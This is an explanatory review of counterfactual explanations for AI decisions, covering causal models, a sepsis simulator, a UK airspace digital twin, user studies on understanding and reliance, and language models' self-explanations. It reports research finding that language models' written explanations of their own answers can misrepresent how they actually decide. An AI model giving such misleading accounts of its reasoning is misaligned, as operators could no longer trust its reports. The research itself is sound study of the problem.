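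This settles the answer inside the simulator only because a programmer has already chosen a rule for B. Under the rule "U is below 0.6", the simulator shows B failing, and under "U is above 0.4", it shows B succeeding. Both rules pass any test that compares success rates with records, so the programmer may not have realised that the choice mattered.

The method works best when the random numbers represent something physical that the action does not affect, such as a gust of wind that blows whichever way the ship turns. This independence is a weaker assumption for another crew's reaction, because a random number that makes the crew brake late when the ship turns may have no particular meaning if the ship slows down instead.

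If the foil makes the program draw one extra random number, every later random event gets a different number than before, and the two rollouts no longer have the same wind. Engineers can avoid this by giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers.

### Assuming a form for the chance events

Sometimes there is no simulator with known chance events, only records from which researchers estimate how likely each outcome is after each action. They then have to assume how chance produces the outcomes. Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four possible outcomes:

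| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the action taken | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Probability after the foil | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A program could divide the range from 0 to 1 into one stretch per outcome and pick the outcome whose stretch contains U. The order of the stretches doesn't affect any of the probabilities, but it can change which outcome the foil would have led to. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, then U must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the foil would have led to outcome 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the foil would have led to outcome 4.

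Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the foil makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. It allows the result to change from outcome i to outcome j only if the foil multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. They then propose a mechanism that meets this condition, the Gumbel-max model:

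outcome = the j with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, and the gⱼ are independent random numbers from the standard Gumbel distribution. To compute a counterfactual, a program draws many sets of these numbers and keeps only the sets that produce the outcome that occurred. It then replaces the probabilities with those for the foil and checks which outcome has the highest value in each set. In the example, the foil would have led to outcome 2 again with a probability of about 77%, and to outcome 4 with about 23%.

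Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, meaning that the action with the higher success rate succeeds whenever the other one would. For A and B, this means that B would certainly have failed too. That answer is right for mild and severe faults, but exactly wrong when the two remedies cure different faults. They also state that data alone cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that produces the same probabilities.

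*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) builds on this mechanism to find how a past series of decisions could have led to a better outcome with at most k actions changed. The algorithm always finds the best such alternative, and the paper applies it to real data from cognitive behavioural therapy. But the alternative is the best only if the Gumbel-max model correctly describes how chance works, and a therapist reading the result could easily miss that condition.

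The mechanism itself can also produce odd answers. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a three-state example in which the observed event provides no information about which of two other states would have been more likely. Their probabilities should therefore not change, but the Gumbel-max model raises one and lowers the other.

### A range of answers

A more cautious approach is to report the range of answers compatible with the data. A fails in 30% of cases and B in 40%, so B may fail in all the cases where A does, or in none of them. The probability that B would have succeeded where A failed could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the range gives an investigator no information.

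If B succeeded in 90% of cases, the range would be more useful. B would fail in only 10% of all cases, so it could fail in at most a third of the 30% in which A fails. An investigator could then conclude that B would have had at least a 67% chance of succeeding, whatever the mechanism. But if the investigator could tell from the records only that B's success rate was between 85% and 95%, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 50%.

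Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, compute such ranges for series of decisions, allowing for both an unknown mechanism and limited data. A direct search would be impractical for all but tiny problems because it has to consider every possible rule for what follows from each action in each situation, and ten situations with two actions already allow 10²⁰ rules. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that avoid this search, then look for the fewest changes of action that would have achieved the desired result under every model in the range. For example, the method would not count a changed dose as sufficient if it saves the patient according to the best estimate but the patient dies anyway under other models that fit the records equally well.

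Lally and colleagues acknowledge that without further assumptions the ranges tend to be wide, often the full 0 to 1, and that the uncertainty grows over several steps. They therefore assume counterfactual stability and a second condition, under which observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual. For A and B, stability alone shrinks the range to a single value, 0, which again means that B would certainly have failed. The narrower ranges are useful to an investigator who has reason to believe the assumptions, but an interface that shows these ranges should also show the ones calculated without the assumptions.

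### When the planner and the simulator share a mistake

An AI often plans with the same model that later produces the explanation. If an error in the model leads the AI to recommend a bad action, the rollout will show that action going well. Two rollouts that agree with the recommendation only repeat the calculation that produced it, so they are not independent evidence for it.

Oberst and Sontag built a case of this kind with a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated patients had four vital signs, including glucose, and 20% had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate more. Nearly optimal simulated doctors treated 1,000 patients. Oberst and Sontag then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, learned a model from the remaining data, and trained a treatment policy on that model.

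The researchers deliberately made the new policy worse than the doctors, but the usual checks did not reveal this. A statistical method that reweights the recorded cases rated the policy above the doctors, and so did simulations in the learned model. Counterfactuals from the same model were just as optimistic. In 10% of all cases, the patient had died but the model's most common counterfactual was that the patient would have recovered under the new policy.

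Looking at one of these patients revealed the problem. The new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, yet all five counterfactuals showed the patient leaving hospital soon afterwards. In the records without glucose, patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped, so the model predicted the same for this patient.

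The counterfactuals were useful here because they pointed to specific cases that a doctor could check against the patient's chart, which did include glucose. Without the chart, the same rollouts would have made a dangerous policy look good. The researchers created this error on purpose, so the study doesn't show how common such errors are. But it shows that operators need some information the model did not use, such as a chart, a look out of the window or a call to the other ship.

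The same study also shows how a foil can look bad merely because the data lack examples of it. Where the records contained no example of a treatment in a given condition, the researchers assumed that the patient would die. This was sensible for training because it kept the policy away from untested treatments. But a doctor who asked to see such a treatment in a rollout would have seen the simulated patient die, regardless of how well the treatment might actually work.

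Engineers can reduce the problem by building the explanation on a different simulator from the one used for planning, although two simulators built from the same records may have the same gaps. They can also compare past rollouts with what happened, but only for actions that somebody took. If operators nearly always accept the AI's recommendations, engineers can gradually confirm or correct the rollouts of those recommendations, but the rollouts of rejected alternatives will remain largely unchecked.

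### Measuring a simulator of UK airspace

A project in air traffic control shows what careful checking involves. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that takes in data from the original. The twin covers the upper airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It is mainly for training and testing AI agents that direct aircraft, and it is not in operational use. A companion paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), sets out what evidence would show that the twin is good enough for what-if estimates of this kind.

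Keane and colleagues distinguish accuracy, meaning how closely the twin matches recorded data, from fidelity, meaning how realistically it represents the airspace. A twin could predict speeds accurately and still lack fidelity if it left out a type of instruction controllers use. Because the twin gives a spread of possible trajectories, they also ask whether the spread matches the variation among real flights and how often it includes the aircraft's actual trajectory.

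To measure accuracy, Pepper and colleagues started the twin from real traffic in one week of July 2019, let it predict what the aircraft would do, and compared the predictions with the records. For descending Boeing 737-800s, they report the average error next to that of BADA, the industry's standard model:

| Average error | Digital twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.77 | 22.95 |
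| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin is clearly better, but an error of 566 feet per minute still matters. Controllers must keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically when they are less than five nautical miles apart horizontally. If the error persisted in one direction, it would use up that 1,000 feet in under two minutes. Keane and colleagues also give July to September 2019 as the predictor's training period. Unless they excluded the test week from the training data, errors in other weeks may be larger.

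To measure uncertainty, the team compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent, using two measures of the distance between the distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.158, so the shares of real and simulated aircraft that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds, which is roughly the average difference between descent times when both sets are ordered from fastest to slowest and paired. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that such distances are difficult to interpret, and regulators have not yet set a threshold for them.

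A match between distributions supports forecasts about a type of aircraft, but it does not show that the twin is right about a particular flight, just as the success rates of A and B did not show what would have happened on one occasion. The twin currently models each type of aircraft and does not adjust to the individual aircraft on the radar, and controllers usually don't know an aircraft's mass or how quickly its pilot will respond. Pepper and colleagues list this as a limit on short-term predictions for individual flights and are working on it.

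The team also replayed 31 exercises from the air traffic control training college, giving the simulated aircraft the same instructions trainees had given. In every exercise, the average errors were well below the limits instructors had suggested, 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically. This is good evidence that the twin reproduces the college's exercises. But the test compares one simulator with another, and an average over many aircraft could hide a few large errors.

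An operator would also need to know how far ahead a prediction remains reliable. Keane and colleagues plan to measure errors over the six seconds between radar updates and over the time from one instruction to the next. They would reset the simulated aircraft to their real positions after each interval. Small errors in these tests would not show that a ten-minute rollout is accurate, because errors can build up without the resets. A controller's display should therefore show the error measured as far ahead as the rollout extends.

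The twin cannot simulate some foils. It does not yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. Aircraft outside the simulated sectors follow recorded or live data, so they do not respond to what happens inside. Keane and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which the twin is valid and warning users when a situation falls outside them. They do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is good enough for its intended uses.

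The twin reduces the shared-error problem in one respect. Agents receive only a wind forecast, and the twin can move the aircraft with a different, hidden wind, so agents cannot simply learn the exact wind it uses. But they still train with the twin's model of how aircraft climb and descend, and a what-if display built on the same twin would repeat any mistake in that model. So far, the team has assessed the twin by itself. Pepper and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a twin and the agents that use it should be assured separately or together.

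## Whether counterfactuals help people understand the AI

An operator can learn nothing, or something false, from a correct counterfactual. Researchers have several tests of what people learn, and a person can easily do well on one and badly on another.

An operator who has watched the pump model for a few weeks might conclude that it advises a shutdown whenever the temperature is above 80 °C. The model actually advises a shutdown whenever its score s, which also depends on vibration, is above 0. If the vibration usually stays close to 4 mm/s, the operator's rule predicts almost all of the model's advice. But at 86 °C and 5 mm/s, the rule wrongly implies that cooling the pump to 79 °C would end the shutdown advice. The vibration would keep s at 0.4, so the model would still advise a shutdown.

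### Five tests that can disagree

Studies of explanations mostly use five tests:

- In a prediction test, people say what the AI will do in a new case.
- In a flipping test, people change an input so that the AI's output changes. (Some papers call this counterfactual simulation, although no simulator is involved.)
- In a fault test, people try to tell that something is wrong with the AI, as in the Space Invaders study.
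- In a task test, people do the job that the AI is there to help with, such as estimating a price.
- In a questionnaire, people say how well they understood the AI or how helpful the explanation was.

The pump operator would pass the prediction test, fail the flipping test and probably report a good understanding. An operator who knew the exact formula would pass both tests but could still make a bad decision, because they can't tell from the formula that the vibration sensor is broken. If the model is usually right, an operator can also make mostly good decisions without understanding it, by always following it.

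*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) cites experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could easily predict the output of a clear model with few inputs, but this did not bring their own behaviour closer to the model's predictions or help them spot its faulty ones. The paper also cites van der Waa and colleagues, who found no correlation between how understandable people considered a system and how well they performed on any objective measure.

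### Feeding imaginary aliens

The most favourable results come from the Alien Zoo, the online game that Kuhl described to AIhub. Kuhl and colleagues invented the animals and their diet so that no player could have prior knowledge of them. Players feed a pack of these animals 12 times, each time choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a trained model determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. After every second choice, all players see a summary of their last two choices and the results. One group also sees a counterfactual for each choice, which is an alternative that would have given a better result.

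In the first experiment, adding leaves of plant 2, up to five, made the pack grow only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. At the end, none of the 19 players without counterfactuals had more than two aliens, the smallest pack the game allows. The 20 players with counterfactuals improved steadily and had significantly larger packs from the ninth choice on. In the second experiment, with 43 players, plant 5 no longer mattered. Some players without counterfactuals now improved, but the group with counterfactuals was ahead from the fifth choice on.

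The counterfactuals clearly helped people play better, but it is less clear that they helped people understand the model. Each counterfactual is itself a better answer, so a player who copies it into the next round will do well even without knowing why it works.

The researchers also asked players which plants mattered. A player could classify up to five plants correctly, and guessing would give 2.5 on average. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals averaged 3.0 and the others 1.9. For the second, the preprint *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) reports averages of 3.2 with counterfactuals and 3.0 without, and the difference was not significant. But every player with counterfactuals named plant 2, the most important one, and only 57% of the others did. So the players with counterfactuals seem to have learned something about the model, and a count of correct plants is probably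 too coarse to measure it.

Players with counterfactuals also rated the feedback as more helpful in both experiments, unlike in the version of the game that Kuhl described to AIhub. But one item on the questionnaire gave a very misleading picture. In the first experiment, players without counterfactuals gave "I understood the feedback" an average of 4.1 out of 5, although none of them had managed to make their pack grow. They had understood a summary of their own choices, which isn't the same as understanding what the aliens needed. (The paper reports that this score was significantly higher than the other group's 3.7. But the difference is only about as large as its standard error, so it may well be noise.)

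Two related experiments compared kinds of counterfactual. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), one group received the closest counterfactual and the other received a "plausible" one, which had to come from the model's training data. Among the 74 people who passed the quality checks, those given the closest counterfactuals had larger packs after the last two choices, although the researchers had expected plausible counterfactuals to work better. The groups named the relevant plants about equally well and gave the explanations similar ratings.

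The lead in the last two rounds may come from a handful of players. This version of the game multiplied the pack by a growth rate, so a few good rounds in a row could produce an enormous pack. According to a footnote in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, the designers replaced multiplication with addition because individual players could otherwise dominate the averages.

The other experiment, *For Better or Worse* (2023), had 161 participants and varied the direction of the counterfactual. An upward counterfactual describes a choice that would have given a better result, and a downward one describes a choice that would have given a worse result. Players shown upward counterfactuals did best, and those shown a mixture did better than those shown only downward counterfactuals or no explanation. Copying could explain much of this, since a downward counterfactual contains only a choice to avoid. But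 players shown upward counterfactuals also knew more about the system afterwards than those shown downward ones, which copying would not explain.

### Estimating house prices

Röber and colleagues tested explanations of a model that predicts the prices of houses, which people know something about. They randomly assigned 236 people to four groups. One group received no explanations, and the other three received SHAP importance weights, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Each counterfactual described how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price €50,000 lower, but did not tell people the house's price.

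The paper's abstract calls this a within-subjects design, which would mean that everyone saw every type of explanation. In fact each person saw only one type, so the study compares explanations between different people. What each person did repeatedly was the task, in three parts:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the house's features, the AI's predicted price and the explanation, if their group received one. They then estimated the true price.
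2. For another 20 houses, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction. Afterwards they saw both prices and the explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price. Better estimates raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card. In half of these cases, three of the ten features were hidden.

The results below for the first part are differences from the group that received no explanations, in units of roughly one standard deviation of the transformed error. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

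| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |
| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Importance weights | −0.097 | 0.163 |

Only intervals were significantly better than no explanation, and this advantage was small and might not remain significant after correcting for three comparisons. Intervals and points differed by only 0.04, and Röber and colleagues report that the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. The data therefore don't support the abstract's claim that intervals were clearly superior to the other explanations.

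The real test of whether people understood the AI came in the second part, where they had to predict its output without seeing it. No group predicted it better than any other. The groups didn't differ in their own estimates of the true price either.

In the third part, when people could see all ten features, those who had received interval counterfactuals chose the AI significantly more often than those who had received no explanations. The other two types of explanation made no significant difference. When three features were hidden, all groups chose the AI more than half the time, and at similar rates. Perhaps people who know they lack information choose the AI whether or not they have received explanations.

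Röber and colleagues conclude that interval counterfactuals improve both understanding and trust. A simpler reading, that the intervals merely made people follow the AI's price more closely, fits the results at least as well. Following the AI more closely would improve people's estimates in the first part, because they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. They would also choose the AI more often in the third part, but be no better at predicting it in the second. The study found all three results. This doesn't prove the simpler reading, but a smaller error in the first part is weak evidence of understanding when the AI's answer is on the screen.

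### An app for drivers who have been drinking

The same input can appear in a causal explanation ("Anna was under the limit because she had eaten") or a counterfactual one ("Anna would have been over the limit if she had not eaten"). Warren and colleagues compared the two kinds using a fictional app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. According to Kuhl and colleagues' summary of the results, people who had seen either kind predicted the app's decisions better than people who had seen neither. Counterfactuals helped only slightly more than causal explanations, although people found them more satisfying and trustworthy.

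Four later experiments used the same app and added an unfamiliar one, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The chemical app used the same numbers and logic under different names, such as an exposure limit in place of a person's weight and a pH value in place of units of alcohol. In each experiment, people rated the explanations for 16 decisions and then judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's decision. Some predicted what the app would decide, while others said what they would do themselves, such as whether they would drive.

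In the last two experiments, the researchers reversed every decision and explanation, so the app was always wrong. The percentages show how often people's answers matched the app's, and guessing would give 50%.

| Task | People | Alcohol | Chemicals | Counterfactual or causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | 177 | 66% | 56% | No difference |
| Make one's own decision | 173 | 63% | 57% | Counterfactual better |
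| Predict the app when it is always wrong | 184 | 42% | 52% | No difference |
| Make one's own decision when the app is always wrong | 186 | 43% | 53% | No difference |

In the first experiment, people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but learned no more from them about the app's decisions. In the second, counterfactuals improved people's own decisions, but the effect was small and varied by case. Counterfactuals led to better decisions when the person was under the limit, while causal explanations led to better ones when the person was over it. In both situations, the more effective explanation was the one that mentioned being over the limit, so mentioning the danger may matter more than using a counterfactual.

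This seems to conflict with the Alien Zoo, where counterfactuals about worse results helped least, but the tasks differ. A driver mainly has to avoid a bad outcome, and there are only two possible decisions. A player in the Alien Zoo is looking for the best of thousands of combinations, so ruling out one bad combination helps little.

The results for the faulty alcohol app show that testing whether people can predict an AI's decisions can give very different results from testing whether they can detect its faults. People rated the app's explanations as much less helpful than those of the faulty chemical app, so they had evidently noticed a problem. Yet when they had to predict its decisions, they mostly expected it to be right, even after 16 wrong decisions. In the last experiment, where they made their own decisions, they correctly disagreed with the app more often than not. An experienced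 officer might likewise recognise a bad recommendation but fail to anticipate the next one.

People did little better than chance with chemicals, both when the app was right and when it was wrong. They had no knowledge to check the app against, and they learned little from 16 examples with explanations. None of the four experiments included a group without explanations, so the results only show how the two kinds of explanation compare.

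### Predicting an output and flipping it

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 participants both a prediction test and a flipping test. The participants studied a neural network that used six inputs to sort either wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. One group saw the network explained by rules in a small decision tree, another by a weight for each input, and a third by a mixture of the two. These explanations describe the whole model instead of giving a counterfactual for one case, but the flipping test requires people to construct a counterfactual themselves.

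In the prediction test, rules helped only while people could see them. With the rules visible, people predicted 75% of the network's outputs for wine and 79% for mushrooms, compared with 64% for both when the rules were hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and people working from memory did better on wine with weights (72%) than with rules (64%). Which explanation worked better also depended on the subject. For mushrooms, people who could see the rules did better than people who could see the weights (79% against 66%). Rawshan and colleagues think this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear, which suits rules.

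Flipping the output was harder. In the wine task, people with weights succeeded in 44% of cases and people with rules in 27%. Participants did this test after 40 rounds of prediction with feedback, which should have helped them.

Part of the reason is that rules and weights are simplified copies of the network, which agreed with it on 90% of the cases shown. A copy like this can predict the network well and still put the boundary in slightly the wrong place. If a rule puts the boundary between two wine categories at 11% alcohol, someone may raise a wine to 11.1% when the network needs 11.6% to change its category. Rawshan and colleagues found that people with rules did make smaller changes than others. In their computer model of the participants, simulated people flipped the network's prediction more often when they moved further past the threshold. Counterfactuals computed on the AI itself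 avoid this problem, but each applies only to the case it was computed for.

Every group in the study saw explanations, so the study can't show whether either kind is better than simply watching the AI. It also excluded 300 people, nearly half of those who tried to take part, because they failed simple questions about how to read the screen and the explanations. Operators who skip the training may do no better than the people who failed.

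### Ratings and computed scores

Most new methods for generating counterfactuals are not tested with users. Kuhl and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Mark Keane and colleagues, which found that only one in three papers on counterfactual explanations included a user evaluation, often with limited statistical validity. Other researchers cite the same review for a lower figure, fewer than 20% of almost 120 papers, but they count only tests of how people understood the explanations. Both figures could be right if many of the user evaluations measured something else. Röber and colleagues cite Delaney and colleagues (2023), who found that 7% of papers proposing a new method evaluated it with users.

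Designers usually evaluate counterfactuals with computed scores such as proximity and sparsity. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven of these scores match people's opinions. In the study, 167 people without special expertise rated 85 counterfactuals from models that classified mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They judged whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying, and whether the model's output seemed accurate.

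Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the "trust score" correlated significantly with the average rating. This score measures how much closer the counterfactual lies to examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six scores were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

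The scores also correlated with ratings differently in each subject area. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes had negative correlations with several ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, and for heart disease there were none. Diversity, which in this study means how unrelated the changed inputs are to one another, had a negative correlation for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity, so a designer who used it to pick explanations for both models would probably suit the users of only one.

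It is unclear which users those would be. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants answered on a scale where 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and the paper does not mention reversing it. If the correlations use the original numbers, people preferred larger changes to the mushrooms. The main finding doesn't depend on the direction, because the correlations are weak either way.

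Combining the scores did not help. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model, and on average the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating every time. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, so some of the scores may still be modestly related to ratings. Liedeker and colleagues reasonably reply that a score with only a weak relationship to ratings would be little use as a substitute for asking people.

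People's preferences also change with the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a program that explains smart homes, where written rules switch devices on and off. If someone expected the lamp to be off and finds it on, the program looks for the smallest change that would have kept it off, ignoring things nobody can control, such as the weather. It might answer that the lamp would be off if the motion sensor had not detected anyone. The 17 participants in their study preferred plain causal explanations when time was short, because the wording was simpler, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The study is too small to show how common each preference is, but the pattern is worth testing on operators, who often have to fix a problem in a hurry.

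Ratings don't measure understanding either, as participants' rankings of the COViz explanations showed. So even a computed score that perfectly predicted people's ratings wouldn't show whether they had learned anything from the explanation.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write an explanation of its own answer that often sounds convincing. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies the prediction test to such explanations. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly. The researchers ask the model about penguins and compare its answer with the reader's expectation. If the model correctly answers that penguins can't fly, its explanation was misleading about how it reaches its answers, even though its answer about eagles was right.

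Chen and colleagues measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is how often the model's answers match what readers infer from the explanation. Generality is how varied the questions are for which the explanation lets readers infer an answer. An explanation that only repeats the original answer could be precise but would have almost no generality. They found that explanations from models such as GPT-4 had low precision, and that plausible-sounding explanations were no more precise than the others. Newer models may well do better, but the second finding is a good reason to test explanations this way instead of judging them by how they read.

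An engineer can check an assistant on the ship's bridge by changing its input, just as they can delete the fishing boat from the planner's input. If the assistant writes that it proposed the turn because the second vessel was less than two miles away, the engineer can change that distance to three miles and see whether the assistant still proposes the turn.

### Why the results conflict

Sorted by test, the main results look like this:

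| Test | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | House prices (Röber and colleagues) | Counterfactuals or weights with no explanation | No difference |
| Prediction | Alcohol and chemicals | Counterfactual with causal | No difference |
| Prediction | Wine and mushrooms (Rawshan and colleagues) | Rules with weights | Depends on the subject and on whether people can see the explanation |
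| Flipping | Wine (Rawshan and colleagues) | Rules with weights | Weights better |
| Flipping | Mushrooms (Rawshan and colleagues) | Rules with weights | No difference |
| Naming relevant inputs | Alien Zoo (Kuhl and colleagues) | Counterfactuals with no explanation | Better in the harder game only |
| Task | Alien Zoo (Kuhl and colleagues) | Counterfactuals with no explanation | Better |
| Task | House prices, with the AI's price visible (Röber and colleagues) | Counterfactuals or weights with no explanation | Only intervals better |
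| Task | Alcohol and chemicals | Counterfactual with causal | Slightly better if the app is right |

Counterfactuals look better in the task tests than in the prediction tests, as one would expect if they often help people without teaching them how the AI works. The clearest success is the Alien Zoo, where the counterfactual shows the player a better move. An operator's counterfactual rarely shows a better action. For example, learning that the model would have accepted 77 °C doesn't tell the pump operator whether to shut down the pump.

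The measured benefit of counterfactuals also depends on what the comparison group sees. Without counterfactuals, players in the harder version of the Alien Zoo had almost nothing to learn from, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A causal explanation already names the relevant input, so a counterfactual about the same input can add little. In the house-price study, even the people without explanations saw the AI's prediction after each guess they made. They could learn from these examples, which may have hidden a benefit of the explanations.

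*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* offers another reason for the conflicting results, which is that its players could try out what they had learned straight away. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, people read a series of explanations before taking a test, and those given what-if explanations did no better than those given none. Immediate practice probably helps, but it can't be the whole reason, since the people estimating house prices also practised and received feedback, and still did not learn to predict the AI.

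The house-price model was also harder to learn because it combined ten inputs in a large collection of decision trees, whereas growth in the Alien Zoo depended on two or three plants. Each counterfactual describes one point near one case, and nobody can reconstruct a model with ten inputs from a few dozen such points. An operator who needs to anticipate a complex system will probably also need some description of its general behaviour, even if counterfactuals are useful for checking a single recommendation.

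## Trust and correct reliance

In the house-price study, people who received interval counterfactuals handed more estimates over to the AI, although they could not predict its output any better than people without explanations. Whether this helped them depends on how often the AI was right in the cases they handed over.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what the operator does. Reliance is correct if the operator accepts a recommendation when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. There are four cases:

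| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations the operator accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations the operator rejects. Rejecting a wrong recommendation does not guarantee a good decision, because the operator still has to find the right action.

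### One hundred recommendations

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. An operator who accepts everything makes 80 correct decisions. The designer then adds an explanation, and the operator starts to reject some recommendations:

| | Accepting everything | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
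| Wrong recommendations replaced by the right answer | 0 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Over-reliance fell from 100% to 60%, but the total number of correct decisions was still 80 (76 right recommendations accepted and 4 wrong ones corrected). The operator rejected eight wrong recommendations but found the right answer in only four of those cases, and lost four correct decisions by rejecting right recommendations. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would report a great success.

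With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one would always have produced the right one, and the total would have been 84. Experiments with two-option tasks can therefore make rejection look more useful than it is in a control room, where an operator has many options.

A count of correct decisions also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that each wrong recommendation overlooks a danger. Accepting it leaves the danger in place and adds 10 penalty points, while rejecting a right recommendation adds 1 point for the delay. Accepting everything then gives a penalty of 200 points. With the explanation, there are 16 overlooked dangers and 4 delays, which add up to 164 points, so the explanation is worth having even though the number of correct decisions is the same.

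More trust can help in this example, but only up to a point. An operator who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and accepts 90% of both, makes 72 + 1 = 73 correct decisions. If their trust rises until they accept everything, they make 80, the same as the AI would without an operator. To do better, the operator has to reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure whether they do.

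### What questionnaires about trust can show

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use, anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

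The results also varied a great deal between studies. Chance explains only about a fifth of this variation, and the rest presumably comes from differences in the systems, explanations and people studied. The reported spread implies that the true correlation is close to zero in some settings and close to 0.4 in others, so a designer can't assume that a particular explanation will raise trust at all.

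Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. Röber and colleagues note that researchers increasingly criticise these scales as unreliable and open to bias, partly because people misinterpret the items. If the same people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, liking the system in general could also raise both ratings.

A larger problem is that the correlation doesn't show whether the trust was deserved. It would be just as high if explanations led people to trust faulty systems. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. It also cites work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that force people to think before they accept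 an AI's advice. People using these interfaces accepted fewer wrong recommendations, though also fewer right ones, and performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least.

### Therapists judging stroke patients' movements

Few studies have measured how counterfactuals affect professionals' reliance on an AI. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) asked seven therapists, who averaged 13 years of experience, and ten students with no experience to watch videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. Participants judged how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated for weakness, for example by leaning the trunk. They first gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's score with an explanation and could change their minds.

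Everyone used two versions of the system. One highlighted the three features that had influenced the AI's score most, in a chart comparing the patient's affected and unaffected sides. The other showed the same chart and added counterfactuals in text. One counterfactual gave the shoulder and elbow values at which the AI would have rated the range of motion as limited instead of full.

Each of the 17 participants made eight decisions with each version, for a total of 136 decisions per version. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right in three of the eight and wrong in five. They report that counterfactuals cut over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with highlighted features.

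That figure is 29 of the 136 decisions, and it is really the net gain in right decisions. The paper's detailed counts make it possible to separate the gain from the loss:

| Change with counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 | 39 of 85 |
| Fewer right outputs accepted | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 | 10 of 51 |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |

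Over-reliance thus fell by 46 percentage points, more than a reader would infer from the headline figure, but under-reliance also rose by about 20 points, which that figure does not show.

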